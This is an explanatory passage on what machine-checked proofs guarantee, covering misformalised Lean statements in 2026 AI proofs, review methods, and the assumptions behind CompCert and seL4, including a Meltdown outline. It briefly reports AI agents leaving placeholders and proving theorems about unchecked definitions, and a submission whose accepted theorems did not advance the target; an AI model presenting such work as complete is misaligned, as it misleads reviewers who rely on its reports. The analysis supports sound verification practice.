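AI agents seem less likely than humans to go back and correct definitions unprompted. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, replayed the histories of nine human-written Lean projects, with more than 6,000 saved changes. At each point they asked an AI agent to "take the next step" and compared its edits with the humans' edits. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

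Between 59% and 92% of the definitions the agents modified contained `sorry`, compared with 19% for humans. Humans were 8 to 86 times as likely as the agents to delete a definition. The study measured what agents choose to work on, not whether their statements are faithful. But a wrong definition usually compiles and contains no `sorry`, so an agent with these habits would probably leave it unchanged and prove theorems about it. Newer models may behave differently, and a more specific request than "take the next step" would probably help.

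### Reviewing the statements of the large proofs

For the big AI proofs of 2026, the difficulty of reviewing the statement had little to do with the length of the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem was the easiest. Written out in full, the statement amounts to this:

`∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n`

Anyone who knows the symbols can check the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute. Without the condition on n, 3² + 4² = 5² would be a counterexample, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be one without the condition a ≠ 0. Anthropic counted about 13 million lines of proof behind this line, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives about 14 million. Short statements have needed long proofs before. Bolan and colleagues report that the hardest result in the Equational Theories Project was that one algebraic law doesn't imply another. That result fits on one line and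 took just over 4,000 lines to prove.

Mathlib's one-line version of the Riemann hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 comes from another of Lean's conventions. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean's version must have one. The definition of ζ is harder to check than this one-line statement.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presented this statement 20 months before Alpöge released his proof, so it couldn't have been tailored to his argument. The same project used its definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes. The theorem doesn't mention zeta functions or their relatives, the L-functions, but it would have been hard to prove with wrong definitions of them. After Alpöge released his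 proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that it matched his theorem.

Alpöge's release also contains results about L-functions. The statements of these results did not come from Mathlib. *The Twenty Lines*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website without a named author, tests the twenty-odd lines that state all the results by removing one clause at a time to see what changes. Two of the L-function statements depend on a strict inequality. Without it, they would also cover zeros whose real part is 0, and would be false.

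That mistake would have been fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. Once there is a valid proof, the main risk is that the proved statement is weaker than the intended one or is about something else.

For Navier–Stokes, the statement is longer and needs definitions of a smooth solution, finite energy and an external force. The official problem description offers four statements, A to D, and OpenAI says its proof establishes C and D, the two about breakdown. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* provides separate Lean versions of all four, which reviewers can use for comparison. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that independent review, which included checking that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim, was still incomplete in September.

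Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled it was solved. His reaction is encouraging, but it isn't a review of the Lean definitions. A commenter on the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called a wrongly coded problem statement more likely than a Lean bug, then added, "Presumably that's been checked carefully by now", an assumption that everyone can easily make.

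A correct Lean proof doesn't guarantee that every claim in the accompanying paper has been checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code. Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean lemma requires the first m + 5, so it is weaker, and the Lean proof is not evidence for Lemma 8.6 as the paper states it. This doesn't cast doubt on the final theorem, because the weaker lemma is enough to prove it in Lean, and Bastounis and colleagues don't dispute the theorem.

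They also give a small example of how this can happen. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. ChatGPT found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof of the theorem, even though the argument it was asked to translate was wrong.

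Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate all mathematical prose. This result covers arbitrary texts with all their ambiguities, and it doesn't rule out a competent person checking one short statement.

In October OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for a logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. A Lean statement of this result has to define an algorithm's running time, and that definition is easy to get wrong. If it let a machine multiply numbers of any length in a single step, the machine could pack exponentially many cases into one number and solve 3-SAT quickly. Theorists have known this since the 1970s, and a "refutation" based on such a machine would be correct but uninteresting. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted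 simpler proofs within days. Short proofs in ordinary language protect well against this kind of error, because their readers use the standard definition of running time regardless of the one in the Lean file.

Quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, had the most difficult statement. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reports that the written proof is 1,147 pages long. A committee of five outside experts examined the result before its release and found a problem with the statement. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory really was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission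 passed them.

Existence theorems are especially easy to weaken. If a theorem states that a theory with properties A, B and C exists, any simpler theory with those properties also makes it true. The listed properties must exclude every such unintended theory, and only specialists are likely to know which ones to expect. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The whole process took about a month.

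### Ways to check a statement

One remedy is for someone else to write the statement again from the original source, without looking at the first version, and then to derive the new version from the old one. If the two agree, the derivation should be easy, and it makes the new version a proved theorem too. If the old version is too weak, most of the real work will still be left to do. Proving in Lean that the two versions are equivalent is less useful, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, for example, the broken Goldbach theorem is equivalent to the real one.

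In December 2025, Jason Rute suggested on Lean Zulip that open problems should have public challenge files, so that everyone knows the target before anyone claims a proof. He warned that these files could be misformalised too. Independent authors may misread the source in the same way or use the same wrong definition from a shared library.

Reviewers can also prove sanity lemmas, small facts that should hold if the definitions are right. The most useful one is often an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, because it shows that the theorem applies to at least one case. For the faulty Navier–Stokes definitions, a good lemma would have been that a fluid at rest, with no force acting on it, stays at rest forever. Anyone who tried to prove it would have discovered the impossible lifetime. But a definition can satisfy many sanity lemmas and still be wrong in a case they don't cover.

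Testing known cases works in a similar way, as long as some of the cases should fail. The broken Goldbach formula passes for 4, 6 and 8, which are sums of two primes. It also passes for 11, which isn't, because one of the primes would have to be 2, and the remaining 9 is not prime. Someone who tried only even numbers would not notice the error. Some fields have few known cases to test. For instance, nobody had an example of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions before OpenAI's construction.

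Another approach is to look for a proof that is too easy. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) asks AI reviewers to compare each Lean statement with the original paper, and invites them to find a simpler proof or a disproof, since either would suggest a misformalisation. This would catch the broken Goldbach theorem immediately, but it doesn't help with a statement that is slightly too weak and still very hard to prove. A surprisingly short proof also becomes a less reliable sign of misformalisation as AI provers improve, because it may just be a good proof.

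AI reviewers can look for mismatches directly, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of 92 problems and asked it about six kinds of error in each. It caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Its reports are therefore useful for choosing what people should read first. It was much better at noticing missing conditions than formulas that meant the wrong thing.

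The remaining option is for people to read the statement carefully. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a quantum complexity theory project, AI agents wrote all the Lean code. An author of the original paper and the project team then read the final theorem and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's most basic ones. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a separate review stage in which reviewers saw each statement next to its mathematical source and didn't have to read the proof.

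Reading statements takes far less time than reading proofs, but people tend to see what they expect and can easily miss a misplaced arrow. Reviewers also have to check that the theorems presented support the submission's claim. *ProofVMM* describes a submission in which the kernel had accepted 21 theorems, but the target theorem remained unproved and none of the 21 was a step towards it.

Famous problems attract enough experts to catch most of this. In the January thread on Freeman and colleagues' question, Rute wrote that he wasn't worried about a fake proof of a Millennium Prize problem, because the Lean community would quickly examine it in detail. He worried much more about "the little theorems" that nobody would examine so closely.

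## What does CompCert's proof guarantee about compiled code?

CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Xavier Leroy, a French computer scientist, began the project around 2005, and companies now use it for software in aircraft and nuclear power plants. The proof is tens of thousands of lines long. Rocq has checked it, but few users have read it, so most were relying on a proof they hadn't read long before AI systems wrote any.

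Ordinary compilers sometimes mistranslate programs without warning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe a version of GCC, shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux, that turned a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returned "true". Leroy notes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that such a bug can invalidate, for the compiled program, everything a company has proved about its source code. Some makers of safety-critical software responded by turning off all optimisations and reviewing the assembly code by hand.

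### The theorem and its conditions

Let S be a source program and C the code that the compiler produces from it. Write S ⇓ B if S runs with observable behaviour B. CompCert's main theorem, called semantic preservation, is then:

for all S, C and B ∉ Wrong: if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

CompCert's proof guarantees that if the compiler finishes without reporting an error and the source program has no undefined behavior, the compiled code behaves as the source program does. Each term in the formal theorem limits this guarantee.

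The **observable behaviour**, B, includes a program's input and output, its accesses to variables marked volatile, and whether and how it stops. CompCert's manual explicitly excludes running time and memory use from B, so a compiled program can miss a deadline or run out of memory without contradicting the theorem.

The theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, written OK(C), and the compiler may refuse a program. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so people have to test whether CompCert is useful.

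A C program "goes wrong" if it does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array or following a null pointer. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour. If a run of the source program includes one that CompCert also treats as undefined, the theorem guarantees nothing about that run.

Without the last condition, a compiler could do very little optimisation. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, a compiler that deletes the division also removes the crash. The compiled program then behaves differently from the source, but this isn't considered a compiler bug. CompCert's definition of C is stricter than the standard in some places. For example, it defines the result of a signed addition that overflows, whereas the standard leaves it undefined and other compilers use that freedom to optimise.

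The theorem is most useful to people who have verified their source code. If they have proved that S always satisfies a specification, then C satisfies it too, so they don't have to repeat the proof for the machine code.

In 2009 CompCert's Rocq development had 42,000 lines and had taken about three person-years. Proofs made up 76% of it, or roughly 32,000 lines, and the compiler's algorithms another 14%. A user who trusts Rocq doesn't need to check either. The remaining 10% defines what programs mean in each language involved, and the user can skip most of this too, because the final theorem involves only C and assembly. The definition of the source language took 1,100 lines.

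### Proving one pass

CompCert has 15 passes, each of which translates the program into a lower-level language or optimises it. Leroy and colleagues proved separately that each pass preserves the program's behaviour. If the first pass preserves behaviour from S to an intermediate program I, and the second from I to C, then together they preserve it from S to C.

Constant propagation is one of the simpler optimisations. It works out which variables have known values and does the arithmetic at compile time. In this example, n is an input:

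| Point | Original | Facts known before this point | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a := 6 | none | a := 6 |
| 2 | b := a × 7 | a = 6 | b := 42 |
| 3 | c := b + n | a = 6, b = 42 | c := 42 + n |
| 4 | return c | a = 6, b = 42 | return c |

To prove this correct, imagine running both programs side by side. A state consists of the current point, the values of the variables, and the contents of memory. Two states match, written S₁ ~ S₁′, if they are identical and all the facts listed for that point are true. The goal is to show that matching states always lead to matching states:

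```
original:    S₁   →   S₂
             ~        ~
optimised:   S₁′  →   S₂′
```

This is a simulation diagram. Take the step from point 2:

1. The states match, so the listed fact holds and a is 6.
2. The original program computes a × 7 and stores 42 in b.
3. The optimised program stores 42 in b directly. Both programs now have the same variables and memory, and both are at point 3.
4. The facts listed for point 3 are true, because a has not changed and b is 42. So the new states match.

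The full proof covers every kind of instruction. The initial states match because the list of facts starts empty. By induction, the two runs then match at every step and return the same value.

A mistake in the optimiser would break step 4. Suppose the program had a loop that added 1 to a and jumped from point 4 back to point 2. On the second visit, a would be 7. If the analysis ignored the jump and still listed a = 6 at point 2, the optimised program would store 42 in b instead of 49. Proving the diagram would require showing that a = 6 remains true after adding 1 to a, which is impossible, so the proof would fail even if no test program contained such a loop.

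An analysis that listed no facts at all would pass, since the proof is about correctness and not about speed.

The real proof allows the states to differ slightly, because the optimised program may have a definite value where the original has an undefined one. For example, since 2024 CompCert has replaced the comparison `&x == &x` with 1, because its result is either 1 or undefined. Other passes turn one step into several, or into none. The proof for a pass that removes steps must also show that the pass can't remove infinitely many in a row. Otherwise, a program that runs forever might turn into one that stops.

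### Six CPU-years of random tests

Yang and colleagues tested whether all this effort leads to fewer compiler bugs. They wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, and used it to test 11 compilers over three years. They compiled each random program with several compilers, ran the results, and compared the number each printed at the end. A compiler whose result differed from the majority probably had a bug.

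This works only if each test program has exactly one correct result. Csmith must therefore avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, along with 52 kinds of behaviour that the standard lets compilers choose. For example, it wraps additions in checks against overflow. It also tracks pointers, so that the program never follows one to a variable that no longer exists.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, reserved for bugs that block a release. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation turned off.

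CompCert had bugs too. In version 1.6, the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` evaluated to false, although the right-hand side is always 0 or 1, because the compiler used an unsigned comparison, which treats −1 as a large positive number. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the verified passes. Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover more of C's rules for converting integers.

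Two other bugs produced PowerPC instructions with numbers too large for their 16-bit fields. CompCert's *Module Asm*, the formal description of PowerPC assembly language, deliberately omits this limit and relies on the assembler to reject such numbers. The assembler did reject them.

Csmith found bugs in every compiler's middle end, where most optimisation happens, except CompCert's. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler that Csmith could not get to generate wrong code, despite about six years of processor time spent testing it.

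This is strong evidence for the verified optimisations, because Csmith mainly targets the middle end, but weaker evidence about the rest of C. Csmith generated no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so it could not have caught errors like the one CompCert's developers fixed in 2020, where converting 64-bit integers to floating-point numbers rounded incorrectly.

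Yang and colleagues also never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. Unrelated compilers seem less likely to fail together than the Lean checkers were in the summer of 2026, but the test programs were random and not designed to fool several compilers at once.

### What the proof leaves to trust

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews everything a user must trust besides the proof, along with the bugs people had found in those components. It also covers two research versions of CompCert with extra optimisations.

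| Trusted part | Its job | Bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé report |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq, with three standard axioms | Checks the proof | None that affected CompCert |
| Extraction and the OCaml compiler | Turn the Rocq code into a program that runs | None that affected CompCert |
| External OCaml functions | Make choices for the verified code | None |
| Definition of C, preprocessing and unverified parts of the front end | Settle what the source text means | A wrong array size, among others |
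| Definition of assembly language | Settles what each instruction does | Missing lists of overwritten registers |
| Expansion and printing of instructions | Write the assembly file | Several, including silent wrong code |
| Assembler, linker and C library | Build the final program | Outside CompCert |

CompCert's use of external OCaml functions is a possible weak point. In Rocq, a function always returns the same result for the same argument, so f(x) = f(x) is a theorem, but OCaml functions don't have to behave this way. If f is an OCaml function that returns the number of times it has been called, the comparison f(x) = f(x) is false when the program runs, despite the valid proof. CompCert uses OCaml functions for tasks such as assigning variables to registers, and the assignment function keeps some mutable data. Verified code can check the assignment, but the proof still assumes that the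 function always gives the same answer. Monniaux and Boulmé think it unlikely that CompCert ever calls the function twice and depends on getting the same answer, though they can't rule it out.

The bugs people found were more ordinary. In one, a program had a global array of three bytes and a local array of four with the same name. CompCert used the wrong one to calculate the size of a third array, which came out one byte too short. In another, the compiler printed the arguments of a rarely used arithmetic instruction in the wrong order. One research version printed "and" where the verified code had selected "nand", which gives the opposite result. The proof covers the compiler's internal representation of the instruction but not the printed text, and the incorrect text was still valid assembly code.

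The most serious bug was in copying blocks of memory. The verified passes treat a copy as one instruction, which unverified OCaml code then expands into actual processor instructions. On four processor families, this code had a faulty test for overlapping uses of registers, so the instructions it generated copied the wrong data, with no error message.

Some instructions overwrote registers that the definition of assembly language listed as unchanged. These bugs did no harm at the time because CompCert happened to keep nothing important in those registers. But a programmer could have added an optimisation that stored important values there, proved it correct in Rocq, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code.

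Monniaux and Boulmé found no bug in the verified parts of CompCert. Most of the bugs they did find were in the last stage, which expands and prints instructions, and systematic tests would have caught many of them. They remark that academics have worked much harder on extraction and axioms, where nobody had found a bug that affected CompCert. That record is reassuring, but printing mistakes are much easier to find by random testing than subtle inconsistencies between Rocq and OCaml.

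### Later bugs

The pattern has mostly held since. CompCert's *Release 3.5, 2019-02-27* (2019) lists two mistakes in the descriptions of PowerPC and x86 processors. The compiled code was right, but Leroy and colleagues had "proved [it] correct against the wrong specification". CompCert's changelog (2025) lists a 2024 fix for a wrong subtraction instruction used to reserve stack space on Windows. According to CompCert's notes, the February 2026 release fixes mistakes in how the front end handles `switch` statements and evaluates constants.

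A less clear-cut case is from 2023, when CompCert's developers turned off the optimisation of tail calls inside functions that take a variable number of arguments, because the list of arguments could disappear too early. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) includes tail-call optimisation in the verified part. The proof was probably valid, but the formal definition of C or assembly probably didn't describe precisely where those arguments are stored, so a compiled program could still break.

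Meanwhile, the verified part of CompCert has grown. Its project page lists a verified parser in 2014, a type checker in 2015 and, in 2021, bit fields, which pack several small numbers into one word. According to the manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are verified. The tradeoff is that the compiled code runs about 10% slower than the code GCC produces at its first optimisation level.

### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

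In early 2026 AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, qualified the compiler for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft, with guidance from Airbus. This was the first time the choice of compiler counted as evidence towards certifying critical aviation software. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation (MFC_NG)*, which carries AbsInt's announcement, explains that verification of the source code can now replace some tests of the compiled code. Other tests remain, so the proof is only part of the evidence used for certification.

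The French company Framatome uses CompCert in TELEPERM XS, a system that can shut down nuclear reactors. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how it works. Engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, and a generator turns the diagram into C. A second program, which shares no code with the generator, checks that the C code has the same blocks and connections and runs the blocks in a permitted order. CompCert compiles the code only after this check. Framatome avoids all of CompCert's unproved extensions.

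The generated C code contains long series of memory copies. CompCert handled these slowly and used the same unverified expansion code that had gone wrong before. In a research version of CompCert, Berard and colleagues added a proved pass that merges neighbouring copies and another that splits copies into pieces a processor can handle directly. The unverified code now only has to translate each piece. On 82 Framatome processors, the functions that route input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. The product does not yet include this version, and Berard and Kreckel still expect full testing of every reactor system.

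### What a user still has to know

A CompCert user can ignore how the compiler assigns registers, but has to know whether the source program is free of undefined behaviour. Ordinary tests can't establish this, so developers of critical software either check for undefined behaviour with static analysers, which examine the code for all possible runs, or prove its absence.

If a separate tool verified the source code, its definition of C also has to agree with CompCert's. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, cited doubts about this agreement as a reason not to rely on CompCert for a complete chain of proof.

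Compiler options also affect what the proof covers. Some options for passing whole data structures to functions, or for handling unusual `switch` statements, use unverified code to rewrite the program before the proof applies. The formal guarantee covers only programs that CompCert has compiled as a whole. A 2016 extension covers programs compiled in separate files, but a library compiled with GCC is still outside the proof. AbsInt sells a tool called Valex that compares the finished program with CompCert's assembly code, which helps detect errors introduced by the assembler and linker.

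Finally, someone has to measure the program's running time and memory use. CompCert's definition of C assumes that a request for memory always succeeds, so in theory a verified optimisation could delete the programmer's check for running out of memory. Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

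## What does seL4's proof guarantee, and what does it assume?

seL4 is a microkernel, which is a very small operating-system kernel. An operating-system kernel is the part of a computer's software that has full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can put every other program at risk. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) seL4 does only a few jobs itself, such as switching between programs, passing messages between them and controlling who can use which memory. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs.

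In July 2009, researchers in Sydney finished an Isabelle proof that seL4's C code follows its specification. The proof covers a single program of 8,700 lines, unlike CompCert's, which covers the translation of every C program. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) explains how the team wrote the microkernel and its proof together.

### Three descriptions of the same program

The proof connects three descriptions of seL4, each more detailed than the one before.

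| Description | Size | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | What each operation may do |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated from 5,700 lines of Haskell | Which algorithms and data structures do it |
| C code | 8,700 lines, which become 15,000 lines in Isabelle | How the data sits in memory |

Klein and colleagues rewrote the working Haskell prototype by hand in C because Haskell programs need a runtime much bigger than seL4 itself.

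Description A refines description B if B allows everything A can do. The first proof, 110,000 lines long, shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one. The second, 55,000 lines long, shows that the C code refines the executable specification, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

Both proofs use simulation, as CompCert's does. Klein and colleagues defined a relation R between higher-level and lower-level states, and showed for every lower-level step s → s′:

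if R(σ, s), then there is a σ′ with σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

Here σ and σ′ are higher-level states. The higher level may allow several next states, and at least one of them must match.

### Following one system call

Programs ask seL4 for services through six system calls. Five of them require a capability, which is a token that gives its holder certain rights over a certain object. The sixth, yield, gives up the processor, and the scheduler then picks the next thread to run. (A thread is a running program or part of one.) Suppose Y has just yielded and there are four threads:

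| Thread | Priority | State |
|---|---|---|
| W | 200 | Waiting for a message |
| X | 100 | Ready |
| Y | 100 | Ready |
| Z | 50 | Ready |

seL4's abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread or the idle thread, which does nothing. If threads X, Y and Z are ready, the allowed results are X, Y, Z and idle.

In the executable specification, the scheduler keeps a queue for each priority and searches from the highest down. Suppose W is still in the queue for priority 200. Because W can't run, the scheduler removes it and moves on to the queue for priority 100. X is at the front, so X runs. This is one of the four allowed results, so refinement holds in this case, but the proof has to cover every possible state of the queues.

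**C code.** The queues are linked lists of thread records in memory, and an array holds a pointer to each list. The proof has to show that following these pointers leads to the same X, and that none of them is null or misaligned. Every other function must also keep the lists correct. For example, `setPriority` moves a thread from its old queue to its new one. If it didn't remove the thread from the old one, the C lists would no longer match the queues in the executable specification, and the proof would fail.

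The abstract specification does not include thread priorities. A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy its description of scheduling, even though no other thread would ever run. A user who needs urgent threads to run first has to rely on the executable specification, which is longer and harder to read.

### What the proof rules out, and what it found

The proof relies on invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation, such as "every queue entry points to a real thread". Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants. Proving them took about 80% of the effort on the first refinement.

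User programs can do anything in this model, so the proof covers malicious ones too. If the assumptions hold, no program can make seL4 crash, loop forever, follow a null pointer or overflow a buffer.

Of the 20 person-years spent on the proof, 9 went into tools and libraries, 8 into the first refinement and 3 into the second. Designing and writing the microkernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years.

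The first refinement led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them because of bugs. Students' projects and a port to Intel processors exposed 16 defects in the C code before the second refinement uncovered another 144. Many bugs were typos or missing checks, but these could often crash the microkernel or create a security hole. In one place the code compared a value with null, although the interrupt controller signals "no interrupt" with 0xFF.

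A later case shows how missing checks can make unverified code look fast. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a fast route for short messages. Before this route was verified, a message took 224 processor cycles. The proof exposed a few bugs in rare cases, and the checks added to fix them raised the figure to 259. Further optimisation reduced it to 227.

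### Integrity and confidentiality

A microkernel can follow its specification exactly and still be insecure if the specification allows something it shouldn't. Klein and colleagues therefore proved security theorems about the abstract specification, and the refinement proof extends these theorems to the C code.

To use these theorems, a system's designer sorts threads and memory into groups and writes a policy that lists what each group may do to the others. In a car, for instance, the policy might not allow the entertainment system to write to the brake controller's memory.

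The authority confinement theorem guarantees that a group never gains rights beyond the policy. It applies only if the policy is sensible, which requires that an untrusted group cannot control another group or hand capabilities to it. The integrity theorem guarantees that a thread changes only what the policy lets it change. Together, the theorems mean that no program in the entertainment system, however hostile, can use seL4 to alter the brake controller's private memory. Both proofs took 7.4 person-months, since the abstract specification is much simpler than the C code.

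Confidentiality is harder to define, because reading a secret doesn't visibly change it. The theorem therefore compares two runs. They start in system states that look the same to group P, and also to the group now running if it may send information to P. Everything else can differ, including other groups' secrets. After one step, the two states must still look the same to P.

Refinement doesn't automatically preserve this property. Suppose a specification lets the system set a public variable to either 0 or 1. This program is a valid refinement of it:

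`if (secret) v = 0; else v = 1;`

The abstract scheduler's choice of the next thread could depend on a secret and so reveal it. Klein and colleagues had to remove such choices from the specification and give groups of threads fixed turns on the processor. With these changes, the confidentiality proof took 40.7 person-months.

The confidentiality theorem also restricts how people can use seL4. They must turn off all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers have to poll their devices. No group may destroy an object that it shares with another, because the other group could detect this.

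### What the proof assumes

The first proof was for ARMv6 processors. seL4 now has proofs for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, though not every theorem is available for each. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what a user must still accept without proof.

| Assumption | What could go wrong | Has later work removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | The machine code differs from the C code | Yes, first on 32-bit ARM and only on some architectures |
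| Assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM | seL4 saves or restores a thread's registers wrongly | No |
| Boot code, about 1,200 lines | seL4 starts in a bad state | No, though the team verified the design of an earlier version |
| Caches and address translation | The processor uses out-of-date data | No |
| Direct memory access by devices | A device overwrites the microkernel | No |
| Hardware | The processor doesn't match its formal model | No |

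seL4's proof assumes that the kernel manages the TLB correctly. Each program uses its own memory addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones, and the TLB is a small store of recent translations. If seL4 took a page of memory away from a program but left the old translation in the TLB, the program could keep using the page. In 2018 Hira Syeda and Gerwin Klein published a method for reasoning about programs with a TLB on ARM, but seL4's proof still assumes correct TLB management.

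Some devices can read and write memory without going through the processor. A user has to disable this feature or verify the devices' drivers.

The hardware assumption has failed in practice. On one development board, Klein and colleagues often saw interrupts that seL4 had switched off. These interrupts couldn't occur in their formal model, so a programmer who trusted the model would have deleted the code that handled them.

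The developers also assume that Isabelle checked this proof correctly. They consider this assumption much less likely to fail than the ones about hardware and low-level code, which seems right for a proof written by people who had no reason to attack the checker.

### A true theorem that misses the attack

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, an attack that let ordinary programs read an operating-system kernel's memory on most Intel processors of the time. It works roughly like this:

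1. The attacker's program reads a forbidden address that holds a secret byte.
2. The processor fetches the byte before it has finished checking permission. The program's next instruction uses the byte to choose one of 256 places in the attacker's own memory and reads from there.
3. The permission check fails. The processor cancels both reads, and its registers look as if nothing had happened.
4. The chosen place is still in the cache, so reading it again is fast. The attacker times all 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the byte.

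seL4's formal model includes registers and memory but leaves out cache contents and time. In that model, the state after step 3 is the same whatever the secret was. Two runs with different secrets therefore look identical to the attacker, as the confidentiality theorem requires, and the theorem stays true while the secret leaks.

Meltdown works only if the forbidden memory has an address in the attacker's program. The 2009 proof includes an invariant that the microkernel's memory has an address in every program. This made the proof easier, and nobody then had a reason to think it was dangerous. (seL4's developers later added an option for Intel processors that hides most of this memory.)

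The confidentiality theorem was for ARM processors and Meltdown mainly affected Intel's, so Meltdown wasn't an attack on a system with that theorem. A similar theorem for Intel processors would have been just as true, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack.

Timing attacks were not a surprise, because Klein and colleagues warned in 2014 that their models left out time and that seL4 had known hidden channels. seL4's current list of assumptions includes that the model captures every channel through which information can flow, and its developers comment, "We know this not to be the case." A buyer who hears only that seL4 provably protects secrets could easily miss this limitation.

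### The record since 2009

The seL4 project reports that, since the proof was finished in 2009, nobody has found verified code that departs from its specification. People have found defects in unverified configurations, such as those for multicore processors or Intel's virtualisation features. They have also found small defects in verified configurations, in the boot code and in the assumptions about compilers and hardware.

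This comparison is better evidence than the zero alone, because the same people wrote and tested both kinds of code. It still leaves out cases where the specification was not what users wanted.

Users need to know which code is verified. According to a forum answer, *Which code is verified?*, the proof starts from a list of all the microkernel's entry points. Isabelle requires a proof or an explicit assumption for every function they call, so nobody can leave one out by accident.

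Regulators are beginning to count such proofs as evidence. In the seL4 (2026) summit abstracts, June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, reports that a draft European security standard for operating systems now lists formal proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality among the ways to reduce risk. Before this change, a verified system would also have needed weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors.

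### Amazon's isolation engine

In December 2025 Amazon Web Services announced a similar proof for its Nitro Isolation Engine. This software runs on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors, where it keeps customers' virtual machines apart and protects them from the hypervisor, the larger program that manages them. Mulligan (2025) reports in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that about 260,000 lines of Isabelle models and proofs establish correctness, integrity and confidentiality.

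Amazon's engineers designed the program for verification from the start, as seL4's engineers did, and wrote it in a restricted form of Rust. They used two other verification tools for the locks that coordinate processor cores, so the whole argument depends on those tools as well as Isabelle. Mulligan adds the condition that the "modelling assumptions are accurate".

Descriptions of the processor, the Rust code and the security properties, rather than proof, make up a large part of the 260,000 lines, according to the Amazon article *Isabelle/HOL*. Ali Saidi, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, wrote that the company planned to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, and that it would extend verification to all major components that affect security. Until outsiders can run the check themselves, customers have to trust Amazon's report of the result.

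### What a change costs

Every change to seL4 can invalidate part of the proof. Klein and colleagues recorded what several changes cost:

| Change | Size of the change | Updating the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About one day's work | 2 to 3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | One day's work | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 37% more Haskell code, and changes to 12% of the old code | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
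| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

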